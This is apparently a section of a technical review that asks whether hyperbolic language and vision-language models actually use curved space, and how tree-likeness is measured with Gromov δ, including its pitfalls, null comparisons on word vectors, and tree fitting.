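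## Do language and vision models trained in hyperbolic space use it?

Klein and colleagues' maze agents lost their advantage over flat agents when the curvature fell close to zero, which is good evidence that the curvature caused the advantage. Few studies of larger models include such a test. A hyperbolic language or vision model may outscore a flat one because of its loss function, its training data or the scale of its numbers, so a better score doesn't by itself show that the model uses hyperbolic space.

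### HELM

He, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *HELM*, trained language models that keep every token's vector on a hyperboloid from the first layer to the last. The largest has 1 billion parameters, which they describe as a first for fully hyperbolic models. The layers work much like those of HyboNet. HELM records word order by rotating each token's space coordinates by an angle that depends on its position, which leaves the token's radius unchanged. Attention gives more weight to tokens with a small squared Lorentz distance. The negative of this distance is, up to a constant, twice the difference between the dot product of the space coordinates and the product of the time coordinates.

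HELM is closer to a flat transformer than it may seem. Before each attention or feedforward step, it rescales a token's space coordinates so that their root mean square is 1, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. All the gains are 1 at the start of training, so in the smaller models every token enters these steps at a radius of about 3.7. The time coordinate is then the same for all tokens and acts as a constant bias in the next matrix multiplication, which flat layers can have too. Hyperbolic distance still affects the attention weights.

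HELM has two versions: HELM-D, modelled on Meta's LLaMA, and HELM-MiCE, modelled on DeepSeek-V3. HELM-MiCE has several small subnetworks, called experts, each with its own curvature between −0.1 and −2, and sends each token through a few of them. To pass a point to an expert, the model multiplies the point's coordinates by a constant that leaves the dimensionless radius unchanged, so each expert receives the point in the same geometry at a different scale.

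He et al. trained each hyperbolic model and a Euclidean counterpart on the same roughly 5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, then gave all the models five multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, common sense and science. The last column shows the score expected from guessing.

| Test | LLaMA (flat), 115M | HELM-D, 115M | DeepSeek-V3 (flat), 120M | HELM-MiCE, 120M | DeepSeek-V3 (flat), 1B | HELM-MiCE, 1B | Guessing |
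|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 21.1 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.8 | 20 |
| HellaSwag | 25.3 | 25.9 | 25.2 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.5 | 25 |
| OpenbookQA | 25.3 | 27.0 | 23.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 28.4 | 25 |
| MMLU | 23.8 | 25.8 | 24.2 | 24.7 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 21.0 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 23.5 | 22.7 | 23.7 | 25 |
| Average | 23.3 | 24.0 | 22.8 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 24.9 | 24 |

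The hyperbolic models score 0.7 to 1.4 points higher on average than their flat counterparts, but all six averages are within 1.2 points of chance. The largest single gap, 4 points, is on OpenbookQA, which has only 500 questions. Two models guessing at random would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so random guessing would rarely score more than a point from 25 percent. The larger flat model's 23.6 percent therefore suggests that it picks some answer letters more often than others. Such a bias could just as easily raise another model's score above 25 percent without any knowledge of the answers.

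A variant of HELM-MiCE with the same curvature for every expert averaged 23.7 percent, compared with 24.2 for the standard version. That gap is also too small to interpret, and if it is real, it may come from the change of scale. The models were trained on 5 billion tokens, which He and colleagues acknowledge is little by commercial standards. Comparing how well the models predict unseen text would be more sensitive, because that ability improves long before a model can answer exam questions. The published scores do not establish that HELM is better than the equivalent flat models, so they cannot show that curvature helps. The hyperbolic models also took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to train as the flat ones.

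### HypLoRA

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower task. LoRA, a widely used method that takes little compute, leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer's output becomes Wx + BAx. In *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Yang, B B and colleagues (2024) report that token embeddings in ordinary language models look tree-like, so they built a hyperbolic version of LoRA called HypLoRA.

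1. Map the input x onto the hyperboloid with the exponential map at the origin.
2. Multiply the space coordinates by BA and recompute the time coordinate.
3. Return to flat space with the logarithmic map.
4. Add the result to Wx.

Working directly on the space coordinates in step 2 keeps the two maps from cancelling, as they would with a tangent-space layer. But neither map changes a vector's direction, so the result still points the same way as BAx. Writing out the maps gives

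update = BAx · arsinh(√c s‖BAx‖) / (√c‖BAx‖), where s = sinh(√c‖x‖) / (√c‖x‖).

With the same matrices, HypLoRA therefore differs from LoRA only in the length of the update. Suppose c = 1 and LoRA's update, BAx, has length 0.1. HypLoRA's update is then 17 percent longer if x has length 1, and 80 percent longer if x has length 2. Yang and colleagues derive a similar factor for short vectors, 1 + c‖x‖²/6. They argue that this factor gives more weight to specific tokens, which tend to have longer vectors.

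They fine-tuned six models on arithmetic problems and three of them on common-sense questions. The table gives average accuracy for LoRA, HypLoRA and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the length and direction of weights separately.

| Model | Arithmetic: LoRA | DoRA | HypLoRA | Common sense: LoRA | DoRA | HypLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 43.7 | 43.9 | 44.4 | – | – | – |
| LLaMA-13B | 51.0 | – | 51.5 | – | – | – |
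| Gemma-7B | 68.6 | 71.0 | 71.2 | – | – | – |
| LLaMA3-8B | 71.9 | 72.4 | 74.2 | 80.8 | 81.8 | 84.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 73.7 | 72.5 | 77.8 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8 | 82.5 | 88.3 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 87.0 |

These models score far above guessing, and HypLoRA has the highest average in every row. Its lead on the two oldest models is negligible, since an earlier paper reported 44.6 for plain LoRA on LLaMA-7B. On the newer models, HypLoRA leads LoRA by 1.8 to 7.5 points.

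The curvature setting affects the result. On arithmetic with Gemma3-4B, HypLoRA scored 77.8 when it started from c = 2 and 75.8 when it started from c = 1. As c approaches zero, the method turns into ordinary LoRA, which scored 73.7. But a flat adapter could apply the same stretch without a hyperboloid, and the comparison didn't include one that does. Longer updates may also act partly like a higher learning rate, and all the methods used the same learning rate. HypLoRA's gains are therefore evidence that its stretch factor helps, but not that the exponential room of hyperbolic space matters.

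### Encoders trained on taxonomies

HELM and HypLoRA train on general text or exam-style questions. Other language models are trained on taxonomies, where a hyperbolic layout has a more obvious purpose. *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024, a different group from HELM's) retrains encoders, which turn a phrase such as "domestic animal" into a vector. The resulting models, called Hierarchy Transformers, take text as input, so unlike a Poincaré embedding of WordNet, they can place a concept that was absent from training.

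The last step of such an encoder typically limits every coordinate to between −1 and 1, so vectors with d coordinates lie in a d-dimensional cube. He and colleagues put a Poincaré ball of radius √d around the cube, so c = 1/d. A vector's distance from the centre, as a fraction of the ball's radius, is the root mean square of its coordinates. If every coordinate is 0.5 or −0.5, the dimensionless radius is 1.10. To reach 5.3, the root mean square would have to be 0.99.

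Training uses triples of a concept, its parent and a wrong parent, such as owl, bird and mammal. With d for hyperbolic distance and r for distance from the origin, it adds two losses:

- clustering: max(0, d(owl, bird) − d(owl, mammal) + α);
- centripetal: max(0, r(bird) − r(owl) + β).

The clustering loss is zero when owl is closer to bird than to mammal by at least the margin α, and the centripetal loss is zero when bird is closer to the origin than owl is by at least the margin β. To predict whether an owl is a bird, the method combines the distance between them with the difference in their distances from the origin.

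He and colleagues used two tests. In multi-hop inference, the encoder trains on all direct links and has to recognise indirect ones, such as owl to animal. In mixed-hop prediction, it trains on only some of the direct links and has to recognise unseen links, both direct and indirect. Both tests have ten false pairs for every true one, as in Ganea and colleagues' WordNet test. The retrained encoders beat the original ones, ordinary fine-tuning and earlier hyperbolic embeddings on these tests. They also transferred to other taxonomies, such as one of foods.

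Patil, Koutis and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Mamba Meets Hyperbolic Geometry*, used the same two losses with a small encoder of 16 million parameters based on Mamba2, an architecture whose running time grows in proportion to text length. They compared a Poincaré and a Lorentz version with the same encoder fine-tuned in flat space. The journal version, Patil, Pandey and colleagues (2026), also reports that both hyperbolic models beat the flat baselines. The table gives the preprint's F1 scores in percent.

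| Taxonomy | Test | Flat | Poincaré | Lorentz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases (DOID) | mixed-hop | 43.6 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Foods (FoodOn) | mixed-hop | 55.0 | 83.6 | 82.7 |
| WordNet | mixed-hop | 61.5 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| Clinical terms (SNOMED CT) | mixed-hop | 67.2 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
| WordNet | multi-hop | 64.8 | 86.5 | 87.2 |
| Clinical terms (SNOMED CT) | multi-hop | 63.0 | 91.9 | 92.0 |

Here the hyperbolic models clearly score better, mostly because of higher recall, the share of true links that a model finds. On multi-hop clinical terms, the Lorentz model found 92.0 percent of the true links, while the flat model found only 48.3 percent. Precision was similar, with 91.9 percent of the links accepted by the Lorentz model being true and 90.2 percent of those accepted by the flat model. The main text does not specify whether the flat model was also trained with a centripetal loss. If it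 was not, the models differ in training objective as well as geometry.

Patil and colleagues list the radii and distances of six sports concepts from WordNet, which suggest that curvature matters little. All the distances fit a value of c close to 1. In the Lorentz version, the radii run from 0.30 for "sport" to 0.81 for "skateboarding", and a circle of radius 0.81 is only 11 percent longer than it would be in flat space. In the Poincaré version, "skateboarding" has a radius of 2.25, where a circle is about twice as long as in flat space. Curvature therefore affects the geometry of the Poincaré version much more, but that version scores no better on WordNet.

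The distances between the six concepts are within 0.07 of what they would be if the concepts lay in perpendicular directions. As a result, "skateboarding" is 3.12 from its parent, "skating", and 3.10 from "rowing". Radius follows depth in this sample, but direction does not group related sports. In a flat copy of the Lorentz version, with the same radii and directions, the distances would be at most about 5 percent shorter. The curved space therefore adds almost nothing over a flat one for these six concepts, though concepts elsewhere in the taxonomy may lie further out.

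The radii that Patil and colleagues report are harder to interpret because they don't match the equations in the main text. Those equations scale every vector to length 1 and then multiply it by a factor shared by all concepts, which would put every concept at the same radius. Radius could not then reflect hierarchy, which is why He and colleagues had left out such a scaling step. The reported radii do differ, so the program presumably does something other than what the equations describe.

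### Three hyperbolic vision-language models

CLIP, a flat model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns from captioned images. One network turns each image into a vector, and another does the same for its caption. A contrastive loss pulls matching vectors together and pushes others apart.

MERU, which Desai and colleagues published in 2023, maps image and caption vectors onto a hyperboloid, compares them there, and learns the curvature along with the weights. It also has an entailment loss, which penalises an image vector for lying outside its caption's cone. MERU treats the caption as more general than the image because many different photographs fit "a dog in the snow".

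HyCoCLIP (2025) also trains on regions cropped from each image, each with its own short caption. It treats a region as more general than the whole scene, so the full image should lie in the region's cone and the full caption in the cone of the region's caption. PHyCLIP (2026) also uses regions, but divides each embedding among 64 hyperbolic spaces, each with its own curvature.

In *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (July 2026), Kim, Kim and Jang tested whether these models use hyperbolic geometry. They audited seven released checkpoints (saved copies of trained models) and trained new models of all three kinds on 13.1 million captioned images, changing one setting at a time.

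HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP score better on broad categories than CLIP and MERU. In an audit by Kim and colleagues that searched for images of general WordNet concepts, the medium-sized versions of HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP had an average precision of about 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.18 to 0.19 for CLIP and MERU. MERU is also hyperbolic but gained almost nothing over CLIP, so training on image regions, rather than hyperbolic geometry, predicts which models improve. However, the audit did not isolate the effect of that training from other differences between the models.

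### Almost flat geometry

The audit measures √cρ, where ρ is the length of a point's Lorentz space coordinates. This quantity is the sinh of the dimensionless radius, and the two are nearly equal when small. The table gives the results for the released checkpoints. The last column shows how much longer a circle through the outermost image is than a flat circle of the same radius.

| Model | Checkpoints | Average √cρ, by type of input | Largest √cρ of any image | Excess length of circle |
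|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERU | 3 | 0.173 to 0.279 | 0.292 | 1.4% |
| HyCoCLIP | 2 | 0.100 to 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.7% |
| PHyCLIP | 2 | 0.114 to 0.218 | 0.367 | 2.2% |

An excess of 10 percent would need a √cρ of about 0.84, and no image had a value close to that. In the medium-sized MERU and HyCoCLIP, the hyperbolic distance between two embeddings typically differs from the straight-line distance between their space coordinates by 0.1 to 0.2 percent. These models therefore apply hyperbolic formulas in a space that is almost flat.

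All seven checkpoints have c at about 0.1, the lowest value that their training programs allow. Kim and colleagues lowered this minimum to 0.001 in new training runs. In the medium-sized HyCoCLIP, c fell to about 0.009, but the length ρ of the space coordinates grew from 0.64 to 2.02, so √cρ barely changed, from 0.202 to 0.195. In MERU, √cρ fell from 0.297 to 0.178.

Lowering the floor on c changed HyCoCLIP's scores little. With c at about a tenth of its usual value, the model was 1.0 point better at finding the right image for a caption and 0.35 points worse at recognising objects it had not trained to classify. If the model relied on its value of c, the scores should have changed more. But this is weaker evidence than Klein and colleagues' test, because HyCoCLIP's vectors grew, which kept its effective geometry about the same.

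### Cones that include almost everything

In the lamp picture of entailment cones, the lamp extends to √cρ = 0.2 in all three models. Captions typically lie inside it, where the cone formula has no solution, so the programs set the half-aperture to its maximum of 90 degrees. Such a cone contains nearly half of all space. The image regions in HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP have an average √cρ close to 0.2, and a point just outside the lamp, at 0.206, still has a half-aperture of 76 degrees.

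Few images fall outside such wide cones. In the newly trained models with the usual floor, the share of images outside their caption's cone was at most 0.4 percent for HyCoCLIP, 3 to 5 percent for MERU and 9 to 14 percent for PHyCLIP. The width of the cones explains much of this, so the low rates are weaker evidence of hierarchy than they would be if the cones were narrow.

The cones carry some information. In most comparisons, a matching image was 24 to 97 percentage points more likely to lie in a cone than a randomly chosen image. But the contrastive loss already makes images point in similar directions to their captions, which could produce the same result in a model that does not represent some concepts as more general than others.

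### Radius and specificity

If radius reflects specificity, "rose" should lie further out than "flowers". Kim and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-100, an image collection whose 100 classes are sorted into 20 broader groups. They counted how often a class lay further out than its own group, then repeated the count with the pairs shuffled. The shuffled count controls for the possibility that class names lie further out than group names in general, perhaps because of their wording.

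None of the released hyperbolic models did detectably better with the true pairs than with shuffled ones. The largest difference was about 5 percentage points, and in that case the model did better with the shuffled pairs. Some newly trained models gave positive results, but none did so in all three repetitions of a run. Even flat CLIP, measured before it scales its vectors to equal length, passed the threshold at one of three sizes.

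Kim and colleagues checked the test's sensitivity by planting artificial orderings of known strength. An ordering had to raise the count by 13.5 percentage points before the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The test could easily have missed an ordering that raised the count by 5 or 10 points, so the result does not show that radius carries no information about specificity.

Two other tests found weak signals. In the medium-sized MERU, specific concepts lay slightly further out than general ones within the same branch. Full captions also tended to lie further out than the captions of their own regions, even after corrections for length, while flat CLIP showed the opposite order. But in the released medium-sized models, radius added at most 0.025 percentage points to the variance explained by angle when telling which captions belonged together.

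Kim and colleagues also tried to use the hierarchy directly. They started from a specific concept, moved towards the origin and looked up the nearest WordNet concept at each step, which should give steadily more general concepts. When they limited the search to the starting concept's true ancestors, all four models in the main test got the order partly right, but none reached the threshold they had set in advance for a usable hierarchy. When the search covered all concepts, only the small MERU showed any of the right order, and only weakly. At the worst step, unrelated concepts that turn up in many searches made up 86.5 to 99 percent of the results.

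Earlier studies reported that distances in hyperbolic models follow WordNet distances better than distances in CLIP do. The audit found the same for the CIFAR-100 classes, with correlations of about 0.46 to 0.49 for the medium-sized hyperbolic models and 0.37 for CLIP. But the correlations come from angles, and adding differences in radius explained at most 0.3 percentage points more of the variance. HyCoCLIP's correlation was highest, at 0.51, in the runs where c had fallen to 0.009.

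### Why the curvature collapses

The entailment loss gives these models a reason to reduce c. A cone's half-aperture ω satisfies

sin ω = min(1, 0.2/(√cρ)).

For a caption whose space coordinates have length 1, the cone's half-aperture is 11.5 degrees at c = 1, 39 degrees at c = 0.1, and 90 degrees at c = 0.04 or below. Lowering c thus widens every cone and brings in images that were outside. This reduces the loss even if the model has learned nothing about which things are general.

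To see whether training takes this shortcut, Kim and colleagues measured how strongly each loss pushed on c in six runs of MERU and HyCoCLIP. c fell from 1 to the floor of 0.1 in about 7,500 steps, and the entailment loss pushed it down at every step. Its typical push was 10 to 140 times as strong as that of the contrastive loss, depending on the run. The push weakened as the cones approached 90 degrees, because wider cones leave fewer violations to correct. In HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP runs with the lower floor, the image regions ended at a √cρ of 0.187 to 0.196, close to the 0.2 at which their cones are fully open.

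The space flattened even without the entailment loss. The curvature parameter still fell to 0.1, but about 2,700 steps later than with the loss. Early in these runs √cρ rose to 1.6 or 1.7, where circles are roughly 30 percent longer than flat circles of the same radius, so the models briefly occupied noticeably curved space. √cρ then shrank to about 0.34 by step 11,000, and to about 0.10 by step 40,000 in the two runs that continued that long.

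The contrastive loss did not keep the models in curved space. Without the entailment loss, it mostly lowered c, though only weakly. The vectors also got shorter, possibly because of weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks a network's weights. Kim and colleagues could not separate the effect of weight decay from other causes. They conclude that the entailment loss speeds up the collapse but is not its only cause.

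### Limits of the audit and attempts at repair

The audit's conclusions apply to one family of training recipes. Kim and colleagues did not vary the number of dimensions or the optimiser, and their new models used one collection of images. All three kinds of model also have the same constant in the cone formula. If the open-cone threshold determines where √cρ settles, changing that constant should move the end point, but they did not test this. They do not claim that hierarchy is absent from the models, or that other hyperbolic designs would fail.

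UNCHA, a newer model that uses the same cones, has somewhat larger radii. Its highest group medians for √cρ are 0.39 to 0.41, where a circle's circumference is still less than 3 percent longer than that of a flat circle with the same radius.

According to Kim and colleagues, Chou and Alam had already reported in 2024 that flat versions of CLIP, including their own EuCLIP, can match or beat hyperbolic ones. Chou and Alam also found that the curvature parameter always fell to its minimum, even in runs without an entailment loss. The audit adds measurements of the radius to these findings.

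In ARGENT, a 2026 model, Huynh and colleagues try to repair the cones. They noticed that a model can also widen a cone by moving the general concept towards the origin, which has the same effect on √cρ as lowering c. Their entailment loss makes the width of a concept's cone independent of its radius, and a second penalty controls the radii. They report better scores than a HyCoCLIP baseline. Kim and colleagues could not audit ARGENT because its code and checkpoints were unavailable, so they leave open whether its embeddings occupy noticeably curved space or are only better arranged by direction in nearly flat space.

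## How is tree-likeness measured, and what can mislead the measure?

Kim and colleagues could check how much vision-language models use hyperbolic space because those models have a curvature parameter and a hyperbolic radius for every point. An ordinary network has only vectors and the distances between them, so researchers looking for hyperbolic structure there usually test whether those distances could come from a tree. The standard measure is Gromov's δ, which is computed on four points at a time.

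### The four-point condition

There are three ways to split four points into two pairs. For each split, add up the distances within the two pairs, and call the resulting sums S ≤ M ≤ L. Then, for these four points,

δ = (L − M)/2.

In the small tree with organism at its root, owl and robin are 2 apart and dog and plant are 4 apart, for a sum of 6. The other two pairings, owl–dog with robin–plant and owl–plant with robin–dog, each give 4 + 4 = 8. The two largest sums are equal, so δ = 0.

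The two largest sums are equal for any four points in any tree. Here owl and robin connect to the other two through bird, while dog and plant connect to the other two through animal. Both of the larger sums therefore include the step between bird and animal twice, and the smallest sum leaves it out. The converse also holds. If the two largest sums are equal for every set of four points, the distances fit a tree exactly, a known result that Houedry, Martin-Baillon and colleagues (2025) restate in *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity*.

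In a flat square with sides of length 1, the diagonals add up to 2.83 and each pair of opposite sides adds up to 2, so δ is half the difference, √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The δ of a larger set is the highest δ of any four of its points.

### Dividing by the diameter

A square twice as large has twice the δ, so raw values mostly reflect size. Quraishi (2026), in *Characterizing Hyperbolicity in Graphs*, gives the example of a square grid with n steps along each side, whose δ is n. The usual remedy is relative hyperbolicity,

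δ_rel = 2δ / diameter,

where the diameter is the largest distance in the set. Some papers leave out the 2, so their values need doubling before any comparison. The δ values that Chami and colleagues list for their graphs are raw.

No set of distances can have a δ_rel above 1. By the triangle inequality, each distance in the largest sum, L, is no longer than a detour through either of the other two points. Adding these four inequalities gives L ≤ M + S, and since S ≤ M, M is at least half of L. The gap L − M is therefore at most L/2, which is at most the diameter. Four points evenly spaced around a sphere's equator have a δ_rel of exactly 1 when distances are measured along the surface, because each point is a quarter turn from its neighbours and half a turn from the point opposite.

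Straight-line distances in flat space have a lower ceiling. Let p and q be the two distances in the largest sum, with p ≥ q, and let D be the diameter. Ptolemy's inequality, which holds in any number of flat dimensions, bounds pq by the sum of two products, one for each of the other two pairings. Two distances that add up to at most M have a product of at most M²/4, so pq ≤ M²/2 and

L − M ≤ p + q − √(2pq).

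If p and q both lie between D/2 and D, the right-hand side is at most (2 − √2)D, which it reaches when both equal D. If q is below D/2, the other four distances form two routes between the ends of p, so the triangle inequality gives M ≥ p and L − M ≤ q < D/2. In both cases δ_rel is at most 2 − √2, or about 0.586, the value for the square.

Albert, DasGupta and Mobasheri (2014), in *Topological implications of negative curvature for biological and social networks*, list the same ceiling without the factor 2, as 0.2929, and describe it as an empirical result. Quraishi proved it for the hyperbolic plane. With c = 1, the largest δ that four points with diameter x can have there is

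x − arcosh(cosh²(x/2)),

which approaches ln 2, or about 0.693, as x grows.

| Distances | Highest possible δ_rel |
|---|---|
| Along a tree | 0 |
| Hyperbolic plane, diameter 10 | 0.139 |
| Hyperbolic plane, diameter 2 | 0.487 |
| Hyperbolic plane, diameter 0.6 | 0.575 |
| Flat space, straight lines | 0.586 |
| Sphere, along the surface | 1 |
| Square grid, along the edges | 1 |

Hyperbolic points are therefore guaranteed a low δ_rel only if they spread widely. Points as close to the centre as MERU's can score almost as high as points in flat space.

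### Estimating δ from a network's features

Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*, introduced the procedure that many later papers follow. It uses the Gromov product of two points x and y as seen from a base point w:

(x|y)_w = ½( d(x, w) + d(y, w) − d(x, y) ).

In a tree, this is how far the routes from w to x and to y run together before they part. With organism as the base, owl and robin have a product of 2, the depth of bird, and owl and dog have a product of 1, the depth of animal. The four-point condition becomes

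(x|z)_w ≥ min( (x|y)_w, (y|z)_w ) − δ.

For example, owl shares two steps with robin, and robin shares one with dog, so in a tree owl must share at least one with dog. The procedure looks for the largest violation of this rule.

1. Draw 1,000 points and compute all the distances between them.
2. Choose one point as the base and compute the Gromov product of every pair.
3. For each pair x and z, find the third point y that makes the smaller of (x|y) and (y|z) as large as possible.
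4. Subtract (x|z) from that smaller value. The largest result over all pairs is δ.
5. Double δ, divide by the largest distance, and average over ten samples.

Fixing the base point saves a lot of computation, since 1,000 points contain about 41 billion sets of four, but the sample's true δ can be up to twice the computed value. Fournier, Ismail and Vigneron give this bound in *Computing the Gromov hyperbolicity of a discrete metric space* (2012), which introduced the shortcut. Khrulkov and colleagues state instead that δ does not depend on the base point.

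Khrulkov and colleagues applied the procedure to features that three image-recognition networks computed for four collections of photographs. The values ranged from 0.17 to 0.26. They concluded that the data were strongly hyperbolic because these values are much closer to 0 than to 1, the value they took to mean "complete non-hyperbolicity". But they used straight-line distances, for which the maximum is 0.586, the score of a perfect square. Their highest value, 0.26, is 44 percent of that maximum.

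Khrulkov and colleagues also suggest choosing a network's curvature parameter from the measurement, with c = (0.144/δ_rel)². The constant is meant to be the δ_rel of the Poincaré ball when points stay within norm 1 − 10⁻⁵, but they calculated it by dividing by the region's radius, 12.2, instead of its diameter, 24.4. Using the diameter and the exact δ of ln 2 lowers the constant to 0.057, which reduces the recommended c from 0.33 to 0.05 for a δ_rel of 0.25. They report that 0.33 worked quite well in their experiments but that 0.05 was sometimes better.

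### Worst case and average

Four unusual points can determine the δ of a whole dataset, as in Houedry and colleagues' example of a large tree with four extra points attached far from the rest. A random sample will rarely include all four. *Lorentzian Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) therefore uses the average δ over all sets of four points, which sampling can estimate reliably.

In *Hyperbolicity Measures "Democracy" in Real-World Networks*, Borassi, Chessa and Caldarelli (2015) compared the two versions on 93 biological, social and technological networks. The worst-case δ_rel averaged 0.52 and had much the same spread in every kind of network, so it revealed little about any of them. In a network of loans between banks, it fell from 0.750 to 0.286 in one year. Borassi and colleagues attribute the drop to a single chain of links that lengthened the diameter from 4 to 7. The longer diameter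 alone would have lowered δ_rel only to 0.429, so δ must also have fallen, from 1.5 to 1.

The average δ is usually far smaller than the worst. In a yeast gene network that Albert and colleagues measured, the worst δ was 3 and the average was 0.004. Borassi and colleagues divided twice the average δ by the average distance and found that this ratio separates kinds of network much better.

A low average does not guarantee a tree-like shape either. In *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*, Gilbert and Yim (2024) construct a graph with n hubs and join every pair by a path of the same length. Four random points almost always lie on different paths. To get from one to another, you go to the nearest hub, cross one full path to the hub nearest the other point, and continue from there. Because all the hubs are equally far apart, the three sums are equal and δ is 0 for these four points.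 Yet the graph consists of large rings, which grow with n.

### Random points in many dimensions

Random points in high-dimensional flat space produce low δ values because the distances between them are nearly equal. If all the distances in a set are exactly equal, the points can be represented as the leaves of a star whose arms are half as long as those distances. A star is a tree, so a δ of 0 is correct, but the star has no levels between its hub and its leaves.

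Suppose every point has 4,096 coordinates, each drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The difference between two points then has a variance of 2 in each coordinate, so their squared distance averages 8,192 and their distance is about 90.5. The standard deviation of the distance is about 1, however many dimensions there are. For four such points, all three sums are close to 181, and the largest typically exceeds the next by about 0.85. Dividing that gap by the typical distance gives an average-case score of 0.009.

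The worst-case score is higher but still low. Among 1,000 points, the procedure of Khrulkov and colleagues should find a gap of about 7 and a longest distance of about 95, which gives a δ_rel of roughly 0.07. In 300 dimensions, the gap is about the same but the typical distance is only 24.5, so δ_rel rises to roughly 0.24. That is within the range Khrulkov and colleagues reported for photographs, even though this cloud has no structure.

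Gilbert and Yim warn about this case, showing that δ for random Gaussian points approaches 0 as dimensions are added, even though the triangles between the points stay as fat as any triangles in flat space. The same warning applies to the low δ values that researchers report for language models.

Outliers and straight lines can also mislead the measure. Adding one point 100 units away from the unit square cuts its δ_rel from 0.586 to below 0.02, because the diameter grows and δ hardly changes. Points along a straight line score 0, since a line is a tree without branches.

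### Comparing word vectors with matched nulls

A measured value means more next to the value that structureless data would give. Albert and colleagues made such a comparison for networks, using 100 copies of each network with a fifth of the links rewired at random. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, did it for word vectors, using three kinds of random cloud:

- an isotropic null, which matches only the number of points and dimensions;
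- a covariance-matched null, a Gaussian cloud that also has the same mean, and the same spread and correlations between coordinates, as the real vectors;
- a permuted null, which shuffles each coordinate separately among the words, so that its values stay the same but its links to the other coordinates disappear.

The main null comparison uses random point clouds with the same covariance as the word vectors. Word vectors spread much further in some directions than in others, which by itself changes δ. Quigley counts a result as evidence of structure beyond covariance if its δ differs from the mean δ of ten such clouds by at least three standard deviations of those ten values.

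The main tests used two published sets of 300-dimensional vectors, a 2024 version of GloVe and the older Word2Vec, which Google trained on news articles. Quigley drew 2,000 words from each, spread evenly from common to rare, and took the largest δ among 50,000 random sets of four words. Most tests first scaled every vector to length 1, because users normally compare word vectors by angle. The table doubles Quigley's δ values to match the convention used here, and it gives differences in standard deviations of the covariance-matched null.

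| Vectors | δ_rel | Null | Difference | Ollivier–Ricci curvature | Null | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, length 1 | 0.191 | 0.213 | −1.3 | 0.167 | 0.075 | +45 |
| Word2Vec, length 1 | 0.172 | 0.200 | −2.0 | 0.134 | 0.052 | +146 |
| GloVe, original lengths | 0.093 | 0.194 | −5.3 | 0.219 | 0.08 | +40 |

For vectors of length 1, a low δ_rel is not good evidence of tree-like structure. The vectors score 0.17 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower values are more tree-like, but random clouds with the same covariance score almost as low, at 0.20 to 0.21.

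GloVe with its original lengths does pass. To find out why, Quigley trained new vectors on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia, using GloVe and skip-gram, the method behind Word2Vec. Quigley then retrained both on three shuffled copies of the text, which kept each word's frequency but gave it random neighbours. At their original lengths, the vectors from shuffled text fell slightly further below their own nulls than the vectors from real text did. Word frequency and vector length are therefore enough to produce the low δ_rel, without any information about meaning.

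### Curvature of neighbour graphs

The right-hand half of the table uses Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the surroundings of two nearby points. Quigley links each word to its 15 nearest neighbours. Now place one unit of sand around each of two linked words, half on the word itself and half spread evenly over its neighbours. Let W be the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting amount times distance. With d for the distance between the two words, the curvature of the link is

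κ = 1 − W/d.

If the two words share many neighbours, little sand has to move and κ is positive. In a tree where every node has three neighbours, the sand around one end of a link must cross the link to reach the branches on the other side. W is then 4/3 of the link's length, so κ is −1/3.

The GloVe and Word2Vec word vectors both have more than twice the average curvature of their nulls. The excess is positive, so neighbouring words share more neighbours than they would in a random cloud. Because branching lowers curvature, this is good evidence of structure beyond the covariance, but not of hyperbolic structure. Removing the densest clusters of words left 73 percent of the excess for GloVe and 91 percent for Word2Vec.

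The source of the excess is less clear. Skip-gram vectors trained on shuffled text had 91 percent of the excess found with real text, but for a different reason. Their graph had hubs with about 900 links, compared with at most 74 for real text, and words near a hub share it as a neighbour. GloVe vectors trained on shuffled text fell below their null, which suggests GloVe's excess depends on which words occur together. Quigley treats this result only as a bound, because the shuffled GloVe vectors collapsed into so few directions that their null is hardly comparable.

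The result for local dimension held up better. By a standard estimate, the published vectors spread out in about 26 or 27 dimensions near a given word, while their nulls spread out in 61 to 71. This difference almost disappeared in vectors from shuffled text.

The study does not rule out a weak tree-like signal. δ_rel was below the null's average in every test on individual words from real text. A taxonomy could also shape the covariance, and the null would then reproduce some of its effect. Quigley also looked for hierarchy among groups of words by measuring δ on the centres of 737 to 909 clusters, and found values both above and below the null. However, two random samples of the same GloVe vectors differed by three standard deviations, so Quigley regards any result within about seven standard deviations of the null as provisional, including the low δ_rel of GloVe at its original lengths.

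### Fitting a tree directly

Gromov also proved that any set of n points with a given δ can be matched to a tree that lengthens no distance and shortens none by more than 2δ log₂(n − 2). For 1,000 points, this bound is about 10 δ_rel times the diameter. A δ_rel of 0.2 therefore allows errors of twice the diameter, which guarantees nothing. For the bound to keep every error below a tenth of the diameter, δ_rel would have to be about 0.01.

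Houedry and colleagues developed DeltaZero, a method that uses δ to find a better tree. It adjusts the distances, balancing a low δ against the largest change to any distance, and then applies Gromov's construction to the result. Gradient descent needs a smooth function, so they replace each maximum and minimum in the definition of δ with a smooth approximation. They compute this smoothed δ on small random batches of points because using every set of four points would take too long. In their experiments, DeltaZero's trees matched the original distances at least as well as those of earlier methods.

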